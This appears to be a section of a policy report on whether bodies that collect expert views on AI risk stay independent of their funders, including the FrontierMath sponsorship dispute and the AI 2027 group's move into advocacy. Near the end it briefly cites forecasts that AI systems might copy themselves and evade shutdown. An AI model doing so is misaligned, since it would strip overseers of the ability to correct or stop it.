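| Who chooses the experts | Team picks the venues and invites every author it can reach | Staff | Anyone can join | UK chose the chair, governments nominated advisers | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints |
| Who sees results early | No published rule found | No published rule found | Everyone, since forecasts are public | Advisers, who comment on drafts | UN staff, who help with drafting |
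| Who approves the text | Authors | Authors | No written assessment | Chair and writers | Panel |
| What data comes out | Anonymised answers, questions and code | Question wording and group results | Running forecasts and outcomes | References, but no votes | References, but no votes |

Governments have most of their influence over the two scientific panels at the start. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the report, and it could presumably have picked someone with different views. The other three bodies choose their own people and questions but rely on gifts, most of which, among those on record, come from the same source.

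### A survey inside a campaigning charity

AI Impacts is not itself a charity. It tells donors to pay MIRI, which sets the money aside for the project. MIRI (2024) describes AI Impacts as an independent group with restricted funding under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a registered charity receives and administers a project's money. The charity may spend restricted gifts only on that project, so MIRI can't simply move the survey's money into its own campaigns.

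The arrangement still looks awkward, because the best-known survey of AI researchers' views on extinction legally belongs to an organisation that is already convinced of the danger. MIRI holds that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until researchers have solved the problem of aligning AI with human values.

The host could affect who replies even if it never interferes. Researchers who recognise the name might be more likely to answer if they share MIRI's fears. AI Impacts reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates, which is some evidence against this, but similar rates don't prove that the same kinds of people replied.

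The results also don't match MIRI's position. Grace and colleagues report at the start of their paper that 68% of respondents in 2023 considered good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. If the host wanted the survey to show that experts expect disaster, it didn't get that result, but it could still have influenced which subjects the survey covers.

Grace has replied to the suspicion that the survey is biased to please its funders. She argues that this kind of work has been easy to fund, so the team has little reason to flatter anyone. She also points out that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to reduce bias in who replies. She says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce bias for a donor.

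Her first argument depends on funding staying easy to find, and it doesn't settle whether funding would have been as easy to find if the first survey had shown that almost no researchers were worried. Her second argument is persuasive about deliberate cheating, but few serious critics allege that.

A funder's staff can also influence a survey by helping with it. Grace and colleagues thank Ajeya Cotra, among dozens of others, for help with the research, and Open Philanthropy names her as an investigator of an earlier grant to AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues don't say what she did, and she may only have suggested clearer wording. Readers could judge for themselves if researchers disclosed which funders' staff commented on the questions or the draft, and at what stage.

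### One funder for three bodies

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported all three of the bodies that collect numbers. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures, a foundation, pays for many of them. These are the ones with a clear date:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2016 | $32,000 | General support |
| AI Impacts | June 2018 | $100,000 over two years | General support |
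| AI Impacts | June 2022 | $364,893 | General support |
| Metaculus | May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Platform and services |
| Metaculus | April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Platform |
| Metaculus | April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Platform |
| Forecasting Research Institute | December 2022 | $6,305,675 over three years | Research on forecasting methods |
| Forecasting Research Institute | February 2025 | $10,080,000 over three years | General support |

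The Forecasting Research Institute received the most money. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* describes the first large grant, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes the second. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts, the kind of panel LEAP became. Smaller awards included $150,000 for a project bringing together forecasters who disagree about AI, a $75,000 prize for the write-up of the XPT, and $60,000 for analysing old forecasting competitions. The total comes to about $17.7 million. The institute's website also mentions other philanthropic grants.

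The three Metaculus grants total $11.25 million and followed a first grant in July 2019. Metaculus also earns money from clients, including those who want a tournament on a particular topic, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*.

AI Impacts has had much less funding. Besides the grants in the table, Open Philanthropy recommended $50,000 through MIRI, $620,000 over two years for general support and $345,000 for the expert survey. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the $345,000 grant. Including those in the table, the grants total about $1.5 million. If the $345,000 paid for the 2023 survey, the $100,000 that Grace mentions for respondents was a bit under a third of it.

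By July 2022, AI Impacts had also received more than $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $250,000 from the FTX-backed Future Fund and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. That page lists only about $180,000 from Open Philanthropy. This matches Open Philanthropy's three early grants, so the page appears to omit the one from June 2022. With that grant included, Open Philanthropy was probably already the largest donor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* lists another $49,310 in funding.

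Some evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy doesn't punish unwelcome findings. It treats AI as a potentially catastrophic risk, yet it awarded the XPT prize for a report in which superforecasters considered extinction from AI very unlikely. It later recommended its largest grant to the same institute. However, one example can't show how it would react to a long run of reassuring results.

Open Philanthropy's influence on the choice of subjects is easier to see, because it states its aims openly. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* says Open Philanthropy expected the 2022 Metaculus grant to give it and its grantees better tools for planning, especially for extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. The funder therefore also uses the forecasts. A platform in this position will probably ask more questions about AI and pandemics than it otherwise would, even if nobody interferes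 with the answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute is a separate charity registered in Delaware, according to Charity Navigator's *Forecasting Research Institute*, so it has more protection from a host than AI Impacts does. Its board members sign conflict-of-interest statements every year and must declare new conflicts immediately, according to filing text on Siviq. But its board isn't wholly separate from its staff. Cause IQ, a database of charities, lists a board member who is paid $73,389. It also lists one person as both chief executive and treasurer, the two officers who are supposed to review the institute's tax return.

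Some of the institute's senior researchers can afford to be independent of its donors. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the early research on superforecasting, takes no pay as its president and chief scientist, according to Cause IQ. Ezra Karger, its research director, gives a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago address as the contact for the LEAP paper by Murphy and colleagues. People with another employer or source of income risk less by publishing something a donor dislikes, a freedom junior staff rarely have.

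### The end of the Forecasting Fund

In early 2026 Coefficient Giving planned to spend around $8–10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. It stopped taking applications in the first week of February. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer proposals than planned, according to its *Request for Proposals*. The fund has been inactive since 30 March.

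Neither the notice nor the fund's page gives a reason for the closure. Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. The expert panel grant had always come from its work on AI risk, so the closure didn't remove that source of support. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving also gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress. That is more than the total of the grants listed above for the Forecasting Research Institute.

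The closure therefore changed what applicants have to prove more than it cut off the money. Applicants to the Forecasting Fund could argue that better forecasting helps with many problems, whereas a fund for transformative AI will ask what their work does about AI. This suits LEAP, but research on forecasting methods or pandemics may qualify less easily. Applicants also now have a reason to present AI as urgent, since such a fund has less use for a panel that keeps finding AI to be an ordinary technology. Nobody has shown that any grantee has changed its questions because of this.

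The Forecasting Research Institute's three-year grant of February 2025 should last until about February 2028. But the institute plans to run LEAP until at least the middle of 2028, so it will have to find money for the last few months. A funding gap then would be damaging, because a repeated survey loses much of its value if it stops before its forecasts resolve.

Organisations that depend on the same funder can also lose their money at the same time. Suppose four organisations each have their own funder, and each funder has a 10% chance of leaving the field in a given year. If the funders decide independently, the chance that all four organisations lose their money in the same year is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If all four share one funder, the chance is 10%. Real funders are less independent than this, because they read the same arguments and may hold the same investments. Sharing a funder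 still adds to the risk for Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts and Epoch AI, which all have Coefficient Giving among their main supporters.

A shared funder also makes agreement between the bodies less informative. If ESPAI and LEAP both devote many questions to catastrophe, this may partly reflect their funder's judgement that the subject matters, rather than two independent judgements.

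### How FrontierMath hid its sponsor

Epoch AI does not mainly collect expert opinion, but it made a mistake that any aggregator could make. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The following month OpenAI presented o3, a new model that scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025).

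OpenAI paid for Epoch's benchmark. It commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. The November 2024 announcement of the benchmark did not name OpenAI. Epoch disclosed the partnership when OpenAI announced o3, but did not explain who owned the problems and who could see them until January 2025, after a contractor complained online.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and most mistakenly believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the complaint quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

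The secrecy mattered because a company with the solutions could train a model on them or use them to choose between versions of a model. The model's score would then overstate how well it handles new problems. Epoch's account contains no evidence that OpenAI did either. But people who thought the problems were private had no reason to ask whether it had, so they probably trusted the 25% score more than they would have if they had known that OpenAI had access.

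Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. An Epoch director had apologised, saying that the contract prevented earlier disclosure. That was true of public disclosure, but it is a weaker excuse to the mathematicians, because the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying.

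Epoch then made several changes:

- It prepared 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so that it could test models on answers no developer had seen.
- It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work.
- It promised to publish the same information about future projects from the outset.

Epoch now also publishes a list of its larger donors and clients. It has kept working with OpenAI, which commissioned harder problems and, in 2026, an audit of the benchmark's data.

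In 2024 Epoch needed a rule against signing any contract that lets a sponsor decide when its sponsorship becomes public. A promise to disclose would not have been enough, because Epoch had already signed a contract that prevented it from keeping one. Under such a rule, the first announcement should say who paid, who owns the data and who can see it. Editorial independence would not have solved the problem, since Epoch was already free to test any model and publish the score. However, a stricter contract might have meant no benchmark, as Epoch had approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI.

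An aggregator could easily face the same choice. An AI company might offer to pay for a survey on AGI dates if it can see the answers a month before publication and stay anonymous until then. The company could use that month to prepare investors or journalists for the result, even if every published number was correct.

### Which safeguards would help?

The largest donor's share of funding is a better measure of a body's dependence than the number of donors. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* names nine donors, with dates and nearly all the amounts, but Coefficient Giving accounts for about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations with a stated amount, or 96%. If Coefficient Giving left, the other eight donors could not come close to replacing it. Epoch also earns money from clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and government agencies, but doesn't say how much.

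Having several donors also does less to protect an organisation's independence if they think alike. AI Impacts has received money from at least five organisations concerned about catastrophic risks, which might all favour the same questions. A better mix would include funders with other reasons to want the answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, had six sources of funding, including the Minerva Research Initiative (a US Defense Department programme), a fellowship from the OECD, and Open Philanthropy.

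Respondents to that survey, questioned in 2019, gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, according to Grace and colleagues. ESPAI's median was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. The comparison is rough, and the difference could come from the funding or just as well from who replied. Open Philanthropy supported both surveys, so the comparison can't show what a survey without its money would find. It does suggest that respondents would still report concern if a survey had a broader group of funders.

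Registering a survey in advance makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result. AI Impacts registered its planned analysis in 2023, and none of the other four bodies appears to do anything comparable in public for its questions. If AI Impacts also published its questionnaire beforehand, invitees could learn that the survey asks about extinction, which its invitations don't mention. It could instead deposit a sealed copy that opens when the survey closes. Readers could then check whether any question had been left out of the results, though they still couldn't tell whether the survey had asked the right questions.

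Open data is the best protection against bad calculations, and AI Impacts again publishes the most. The question wording alone can be enough, as when outside readers used it to correct LEAP's 23% figure. A standing panel of a few hundred prominent people would have more trouble releasing individual answers, since readers might identify someone from their profession and opinion together. FrontierMath would become useless as a test if Epoch published all the solutions.

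Published conflicts of interest help readers decide how much to trust a body. Members of the UN's panel have to disclose theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute provides its conflict policy on request, which is less useful to a journalist on deadline than posting it online would be. Epoch AI goes further than either in one respect by disclosing that it invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that the gains would give it more resources in a world where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge, but investors read Epoch's figures on AI growth, so it should disclose how large the holding is.

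None of the five bodies appears to have an outside board that reviews questions before experts answer them. The AI Safety Report's advisers comment on a draft, after the writers have decided what to cover. The University of Pennsylvania's review board exempted *Forecasting AI Progress* from full review, but such boards are meant to protect research participants and wouldn't usually object to a slanted question. ESPAI respondents answered in October 2023 and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, so the journal's reviewers could ask for a different analysis but couldn't change the questions.

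AI Impacts tests its questions on people who think aloud while they answer. This reveals confusing wording, but a clear question can still rest on a controversial assumption. A review board should therefore include people who disagree about AI risk and someone who knows how to design surveys. The board could publish its objections alongside the results. It wouldn't need a veto, which could let one member block a question for political reasons.

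Such a board would be easiest to add to a survey like ESPAI, which runs every year or so. LEAP asks new questions about once a month, so its reviewers would have to answer within days or review only the questions about catastrophe. Either way, the board would cost little compared with paying thousands of respondents. AI Impacts could start by sending its next draft of ESPAI to Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the survey because of its questions.

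## Can such a body avoid becoming an advocate?

Even a body with no interested donors could steer its readers towards a policy through the questions it asks or the way it presents the answers. Whether that makes it an advocate depends on what neutrality means. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, describes four roles for experts. He developed them for science in general, so the AI examples in the table are only illustrations.

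| Role | What the expert does | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research and stays out of decisions | Studies how language models learn to add |
| Science arbiter | Answers a decision-maker's factual questions | Tells a regulator how often a safety test misses a dangerous ability |
| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the choice, often to one option | Campaigns for a ban on more powerful models |
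| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Clarifies the options and sometimes adds new ones | Compares a ban, a licensing system and liability law |

Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, because research grants come with expectations of relevance. He compares honest brokers to travel websites, which show people where they could go but not where they should. He considers advocates essential to democracy, but objects to stealth advocates, who present a political case as if it were only science.

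A neutral body could be an arbiter, which keeps to factual questions, or a broker, which discusses policies without choosing one. The need for either depends partly on one's view of democracy. According to American Scientist, Pielke contrasts two such views. In the one he names after James Madison, scientists serve competing interests like any other advocates. In the other, which is that of the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts clarify the choices. Pielke thinks brokers are sometimes unnecessary because rival advocacy groups already cover all the options. AI policy has many rival groups, but they have little reason to count how many experts disagree with them.

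A survey project such as AI Impacts is closest to an arbiter, but a survey can only measure what researchers believe about human extinction, not how likely it is. Readers give the 10% median too much authority if they treat it as a scientific finding about the chance of extinction. AI Impacts also writes its own questions, whereas an arbiter normally answers questions from a decision-maker.

An assessment panel is an arbiter when it reports what safety tests have found, and a broker when it compares ways of managing a risk. The UN panel's mandate, which lets it inform policy but not recommend any, allows both. Pielke thinks committees do both jobs better than individuals, who have biases and rarely know everything relevant. A committee is no guarantee, though. He has accused the IPCC itself of stealth advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis, according to Issues in Science and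 Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*

### Choosing the questions

If a survey includes a question about extinction, journalists will probably put the resulting number in the headline. If the organiser leaves the question out, coverage will focus on jobs or false information instead, which would suit a company that wants lighter rules. Neither choice is neutral, though an organiser can make either in good faith.

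The 2026 Delphi study asked experts to rate 24 risks and no benefits. Even if all 272 believed AI would do far more good than harm, their ratings couldn't have shown it. That is normal for a study of risk, but a minister who read only this study would get a lopsided picture of expert opinion.

The choice of thresholds matters as much as the choice of subjects. The first takeaway on the website for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The $100 billion threshold for "catastrophic" appears only further down. With a threshold of $10 trillion, the same experts would probably have given much lower probabilities, and the takeaway might have been that catastrophe is unlikely.

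ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of HLMI is better in this respect, because it covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. LEAP also asked about longer lives and life satisfaction under the same scenarios as its questions about catastrophes. An aggregator could go further and let outsiders, including government departments and critics of the survey, submit some of the questions. This would make it more like Pielke's arbiter, since some questions would come from people who have decisions to make.

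AI Impacts could also measure how much its questions influence opinion. It already assigns questions at random, so it could ask half of its respondents to name their main worries about AI before they see any questions about extinction. It could ask the other half afterwards. If far more people in the second group named extinction, readers would know that the survey had partly created the concern it reported.

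### Adding recommendations

The Delphi study recommends three policy responses based on its ratings: stronger controls on large risks, binding rules with enforcement, and international coordination together with structural reforms such as competition policy.

MIT argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. The comparison is useful, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the ratings alone. It also depends on judging that a standard from other fields suits a category that includes purely financial losses, and that stronger controls would be worth their cost. The study never defined the "pragmatic" efforts that experts thought would reduce the risks, so it can't show which controls would work.

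The authors argue for binding rules partly because the survey found that users and the public are the most vulnerable, while developers and governments have most of the responsibility. The authors add that any developer who slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors, and conclude that voluntary action is not enough. The argument is plausible, and one expert quoted on the site also wants governments to enact and enforce regulation. But the ratings cover severity, vulnerability and responsibility, so they don't show how many of the 272 experts would support such rules. The site still introduces its list with "Experts point to three implications", which makes the authors' own reasoning look like a survey result.

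Replacing "experts" with "we" would fix the attribution. A better study would also have asked for the same ratings under specific policies, such as a licensing law or compulsory insurance. Readers would then know what the experts thought each policy could achieve, and could decide for themselves whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The UN separated findings from recommendations more clearly when its panel published its first report. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened the press conference with his own advice to governments, "Do not wait". He then left the co-chairs to present the findings, out of respect for the panel's independence, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A viewer might still have mistaken his advice for the panel's. The press also reported that the panel's brief on AI agents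 urged governments to act. If it did, the panel itself mixed findings with recommendations.

### A chair with public opinions

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN's panel and campaigns for precautions against dangerous AI. In 2023, before the UK chose him to chair the report, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2026 he signed the scientists' letter asking for an international body to oversee containment. The UN lists him as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI systems.

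Critics could say that this compromises both reports. A chair influences how much space each risk gets, and readers can't see those decisions. LawZero can also make a stronger case for its work if the reports find that existing AI systems are hard to control. Even if none of this affects Bengio's judgement, a government that dislikes a finding can dismiss it as a campaigner's opinion.

His defenders can reply that he doesn't write the reports alone. Nearly a hundred experts contributed to the 2025 Safety Report, and he is one of 40 members of the UN's panel. The text is also more cautious than his campaigning, which suggests that he doesn't control every sentence. The 2026 Safety Report treats a slowdown in AI progress by 2030 as plausible and gives no probability for a dramatic acceleration.

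This reply is stronger for the UN's panel than for the Safety Report, where the writers he leads have full discretion over the text. It is also stronger for individual claims than for emphasis, because dozens of colleagues will probably notice a false sentence about loss of control but may not object if the topic gets ten pages instead of five.

A chair who has never expressed an opinion could still hold views as strong as Bengio's, and readers wouldn't know to allow for them. A ban on advocates would also exclude Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, whom the UN describes as a global advocate for information integrity, a subject close to the panel's work. It would be better to pair Bengio with a scientist who publicly doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe. Any passage they both accepted would be hard to dismiss as one side's view, though they would take longer to agree on it.

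### From AI 2027 to Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, started with forecasts and later added recommendations. It publishes its own forecasts, so it isn't an aggregator, but an aggregator could add recommendations in the same way.

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company builds superhuman AI. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. Its writers stressed that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for predictive accuracy. They based it on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and offered $100 to anyone who found an error. Bengio, one of the reviewers, recommended reading it but noted that nobody has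 a crystal ball.

The group already had some interest in policy. AI Futures Project's *About Us* listed "policy recommendations" among Kokotajlo's responsibilities, and another author, Thomas Larsen, had founded an organisation that campaigned for AI safety.

Vivid stories can also persuade people more than their probability justifies. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled that the team gave the AI's goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If a story contained three such details, each with an independent 20% chance, the chance of all three coming true would be 0.8%. The title also caused confusion, and in November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

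In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040* calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It compares the plan with four alternatives, as an honest broker would, but then recommends its own, which makes the group an issue advocate. The group advocates openly, so Pielke's complaint about stealth advocacy doesn't apply.

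Kokotajlo told Semafor, in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. But according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, he also expects an American president to panic about AI one day and hopes ideas like Plan A will already be part of the public debate by then, a purpose that careful analysis can also serve.

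The group now publishes both kinds of work side by side, as the dates on AI Futures Project's blog show:

| Date | Publication | Forecast or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Grades for AI 2027's predictions about 2025 | Check on a forecast |
| 2 April 2026 | Timelines update | Forecast |
| 9 July 2026 | AI 2040: Plan A | Recommendation, with forecasts of its effects |
| 5 August 2026 | Proposals for regulating American AI companies | Recommendation |
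| 16 August 2026 | Timelines update | Forecast |
| 2 October 2026 | Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee | Both |

Plan A gave the group something specific to ask for. It also drew more detailed criticism of the group's policy ideas than a short proposal would have. One reader of the launch post objected that the authors had not considered that the US government could simply take over the AI companies.

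The group's forecasts probably did more than its plan to win it an audience. Vice-President Vance had read *AI 2027* long before the plan appeared, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Scott Alexander, who helped write that scenario, cited the team's forecasting record when he presented the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That record is a reason to take the group's next forecast about coding software seriously, but it is little help in judging whether the United States and China would keep an agreement.

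Readers of the group's forecasts should now ask whether its plan gives it a stake in the results. Delaying superintelligence until 2040 makes sense only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive sooner. If the group's median forecast moved to 2045, the plan would lose most of its urgency, so the group has a reason to prefer early dates. It already had one, because a late date would embarrass a team famous for *AI 2027*, but the plan adds another.

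Both timelines updates in the table moved the dates earlier. The first, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), forecasts when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements from METR, which outsiders can check. It also moved because a new model had impressed him, and he cut his estimate of the task length such an AI must manage from three years of work to one. Judgements of this kind deserve the most scrutiny because they leave the most room for wishful thinking. The team was already working on the plan, but had not yet published it, when the update came out.

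Some of the group's forecasts may never be scored. It could grade its predictions for 2025, although an outside grader would have been more convincing. But its predictions about Plan A concern what happens after governments adopt the plan. The plan's supporters predicted that it would work, and if governments never adopt it, nobody will find out whether they were right.

Making recommendations also takes time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they published late partly because they were working on Plan A and the regulation proposals. An aggregator with a small staff would face the same trade-off between making recommendations and publishing on time.

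Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He then recommended that they cut the share of their computing power spent on AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%. A senator could accept either the forecast or the recommendation without the other, but might find it hard to separate them after hearing both from the same witness in five minutes.

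### What a signature shows

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The May 2023 statement publicly named its signatories, so it showed more convincingly than a survey could have that some serious scientists worried about extinction. It also recorded the views of people at the leading AI companies, whom ESPAI probably reaches too rarely. But like any open letter, it couldn't show what share of experts agreed.

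Having more signatories doesn't solve this problem. In September 2026, Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for the industry to slow down, while many others considered such warnings overinflated. If the 19,874 addresses AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 had included all 1,300, they would have made up 6.5% of that group. The other 93.5% might have disagreed, agreed without signing, or never seen the letter, so support within the group could have been anywhere from 6.5% to 100%.

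The 2023 sentence also combines a belief about risk with a judgement about priorities. A signatory might put the chance of extinction at 50%, or at only 1% and think that is enough to make reducing the risk a priority, so the sentence is weak evidence about how likely its signatories think extinction is.

An aggregator could easily supply what is missing by asking a random sample of researchers whether they agree with the same sentence, disagree with it or have no opinion. Field came close to this in a small survey, in which more than three-quarters of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But the aggregator shouldn't collect signatures itself, because people who refused to sign would have good reason to distrust its next survey.

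### The cost of staying neutral

Strict neutrality has its own dangers. In *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, the Breakthrough Institute asks whether scientists who fear that inaction on climate change endangers society are morally obliged to promote the policies they believe their findings support. The question applies equally to AI. Suppose a panel learned that several companies had lost control of their AI agents in the same month. A report that "experts disagree about the implications" might be accurate but would do little to make anyone act.

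A central estimate can also reassure people when it shouldn't. LEAP's median answers give 2050 as the central estimate for AGI, but they also imply a 20% chance by 2039, 13 years away. Officials who hear only the 2050 date may think they have 24 years to prepare. For a regulator that needs a decade to hire staff and develop tests, the earlier date matters more. Similarly, a reader could take a 5% chance of extinction as good news, since it leaves a 95% chance of survival.

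A body can stay neutral about policy and still compare a risk with others that people already manage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. The median respondent to one of ESPAI's 2023 questions gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI within 100 years. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is five times the target for a single reactor, and the outcome would be far worse. A careful report would point out that the nuclear figure comes from engineering analysis and the AI figure from opinion.

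Staff could still pick whichever comparison sounded most alarming or most soothing. A body can limit this by fixing the format of its headline results before it collects any answers. For example, it might always report the dates by which experts see a 10% and a 50% chance of AGI together.

Such a body could also decide in advance when to raise an alarm. A panel might promise to brief governments within a week if its members' median estimate of the probability of a serious loss of control in the next two years rose above 5%. The briefing would describe the danger and the reasons for the members' estimates, and governments would decide how to respond. Choosing 5% rather than 1% or 20% would be a judgement about acceptable risk, so the governments that rely on the panel should help set the threshold.

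Without an arrangement like this, members who become alarmed can only speak out as individuals, as Bengio does. A panel that wanted its chair to stop signing letters would therefore have to give him another way to warn people.

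## Do decision-makers use the results?

A panel could brief a government within a week without changing what the government does. In 2026, people who work on forecasting argued in public about how often forecasts change anything. Marcus Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, claimed that funders linked to effective altruism had spent close to $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving any decision. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was more useful.

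Abramovitch compares forecasting with other causes the same community supports, which have kept hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and saved about 200,000 lives through a malaria charity. He argues that forecasters started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it might solve. If forecasts were so valuable, he says, most of the money would pay teams to answer important questions, but it has gone to platforms and software. He thinks the funding continues because forecasting has become part of the community's culture. He also thinks someone who moves a prediction market on AI from 57% to 53% can feel they have improved public knowledge when they have mostly played a game.

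His total is rough, because he added up grants from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets, and he promised a correction after the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had never received the millions he mentioned. The total also covers much more than expert opinion on AI, since Open Philanthropy's known grants to AI Impacts, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute come to about $30 million. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund that year, which suggests it wasn't paying only out of habit. But $30 million is a lot of money, and it is reasonable to ask for a clear example of what it achieved.

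Josh Rosenberg, chief executive and cofounder of the Forecasting Research Institute, declared his interest in the outcome and replied with several examples. He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models, advised senior American national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies. He could not publish most of the details, but his public examples were citations in major reports and a grant programme, partly inspired by the XPT, for AI tests.

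Rosenberg would judge the institute like a think tank or a public source of statistics, whose benefits are spread across many readers and hard to trace. The comparison is fair, but a useless institute could also claim that its benefits are hard to trace. He accepts part of this problem, and says that most evaluations of such organisations have disappointed him and that his own should do better.

Rosenberg also criticises his field, and his criticisms are more convincing than his list of successes because he has reason to present the field favourably. At its launch, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that forecasting had "yet to realize its potential as a tool to inform decision-making". More than three years later, Rosenberg wrote that the impact was still far from what he had dreamed of, and that he was uncertain whether it would be large enough in future. Forecasters had often underestimated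 AI progress, and the institute was still working out which of them to trust. He also wanted detailed research to accompany the forecasts, but on most major topics nobody had written it.

One of his arguments is that governments and philanthropists spend billions on AI policy, so research that improves a small part of that spending could pay for itself. This argument doesn't depend on past successes. If a $1 million survey has a 5% chance of redirecting a $1 billion budget so that it does 10% more good, the expected gain is worth $5 million. If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected gain is $500,000, half the survey's cost. Nobody has measured which probability is closer to the truth.

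### How strong is the evidence of influence?

The table ranks the examples by how much an outsider can verify.

| Evidence | Examples | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Documented decision | Open Philanthropy's grant programme for AI tests | The published reasons and the grants |
| Citation | The International AI Safety Report and reports by RAND, a research organisation, cite the Forecasting Research Institute | That the writers used the research |
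| Briefing | The institute's presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office and the UK's science ministry; the UN panel's presentation in Geneva | That the meeting took place, if the host confirms it |
| Private claim | The institute's advice to AI companies; the Swift Centre's advice to a British minister's team | Almost nothing |

This is not a ranking of influence, because one private conversation with a company's safety team could matter more than fifty citations. A briefing at least reaches officials, which a citation may not.

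The grant programme deserves the most attention because its reasons are public. Open Philanthropy launched it in November 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, to fund tests of AI agents on tasks with real consequences. Existing tests mostly asked chatbots self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy used the XPT to illustrate why better scores on such tests wouldn't settle the debate about AI risk. The most worried third of participants gave a median 7.5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best AI system in 2030 to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU, so scores near those levels would give neither group a reason to change its mind.

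The adversarial collaboration's question about AI systems copying themselves and evading shutdown was more useful. The concerned camp's median forecast was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%, so a positive finding would favour the concerned camp by about 28 to 1. Open Philanthropy wanted more tests whose results could change minds on either side, and awarded $25 million before closing the programme in July 2024.

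Both groups underestimated AI's progress on the existing tests, but their forecasts were still useful to the programme because it relied on the groups' agreement with each other.

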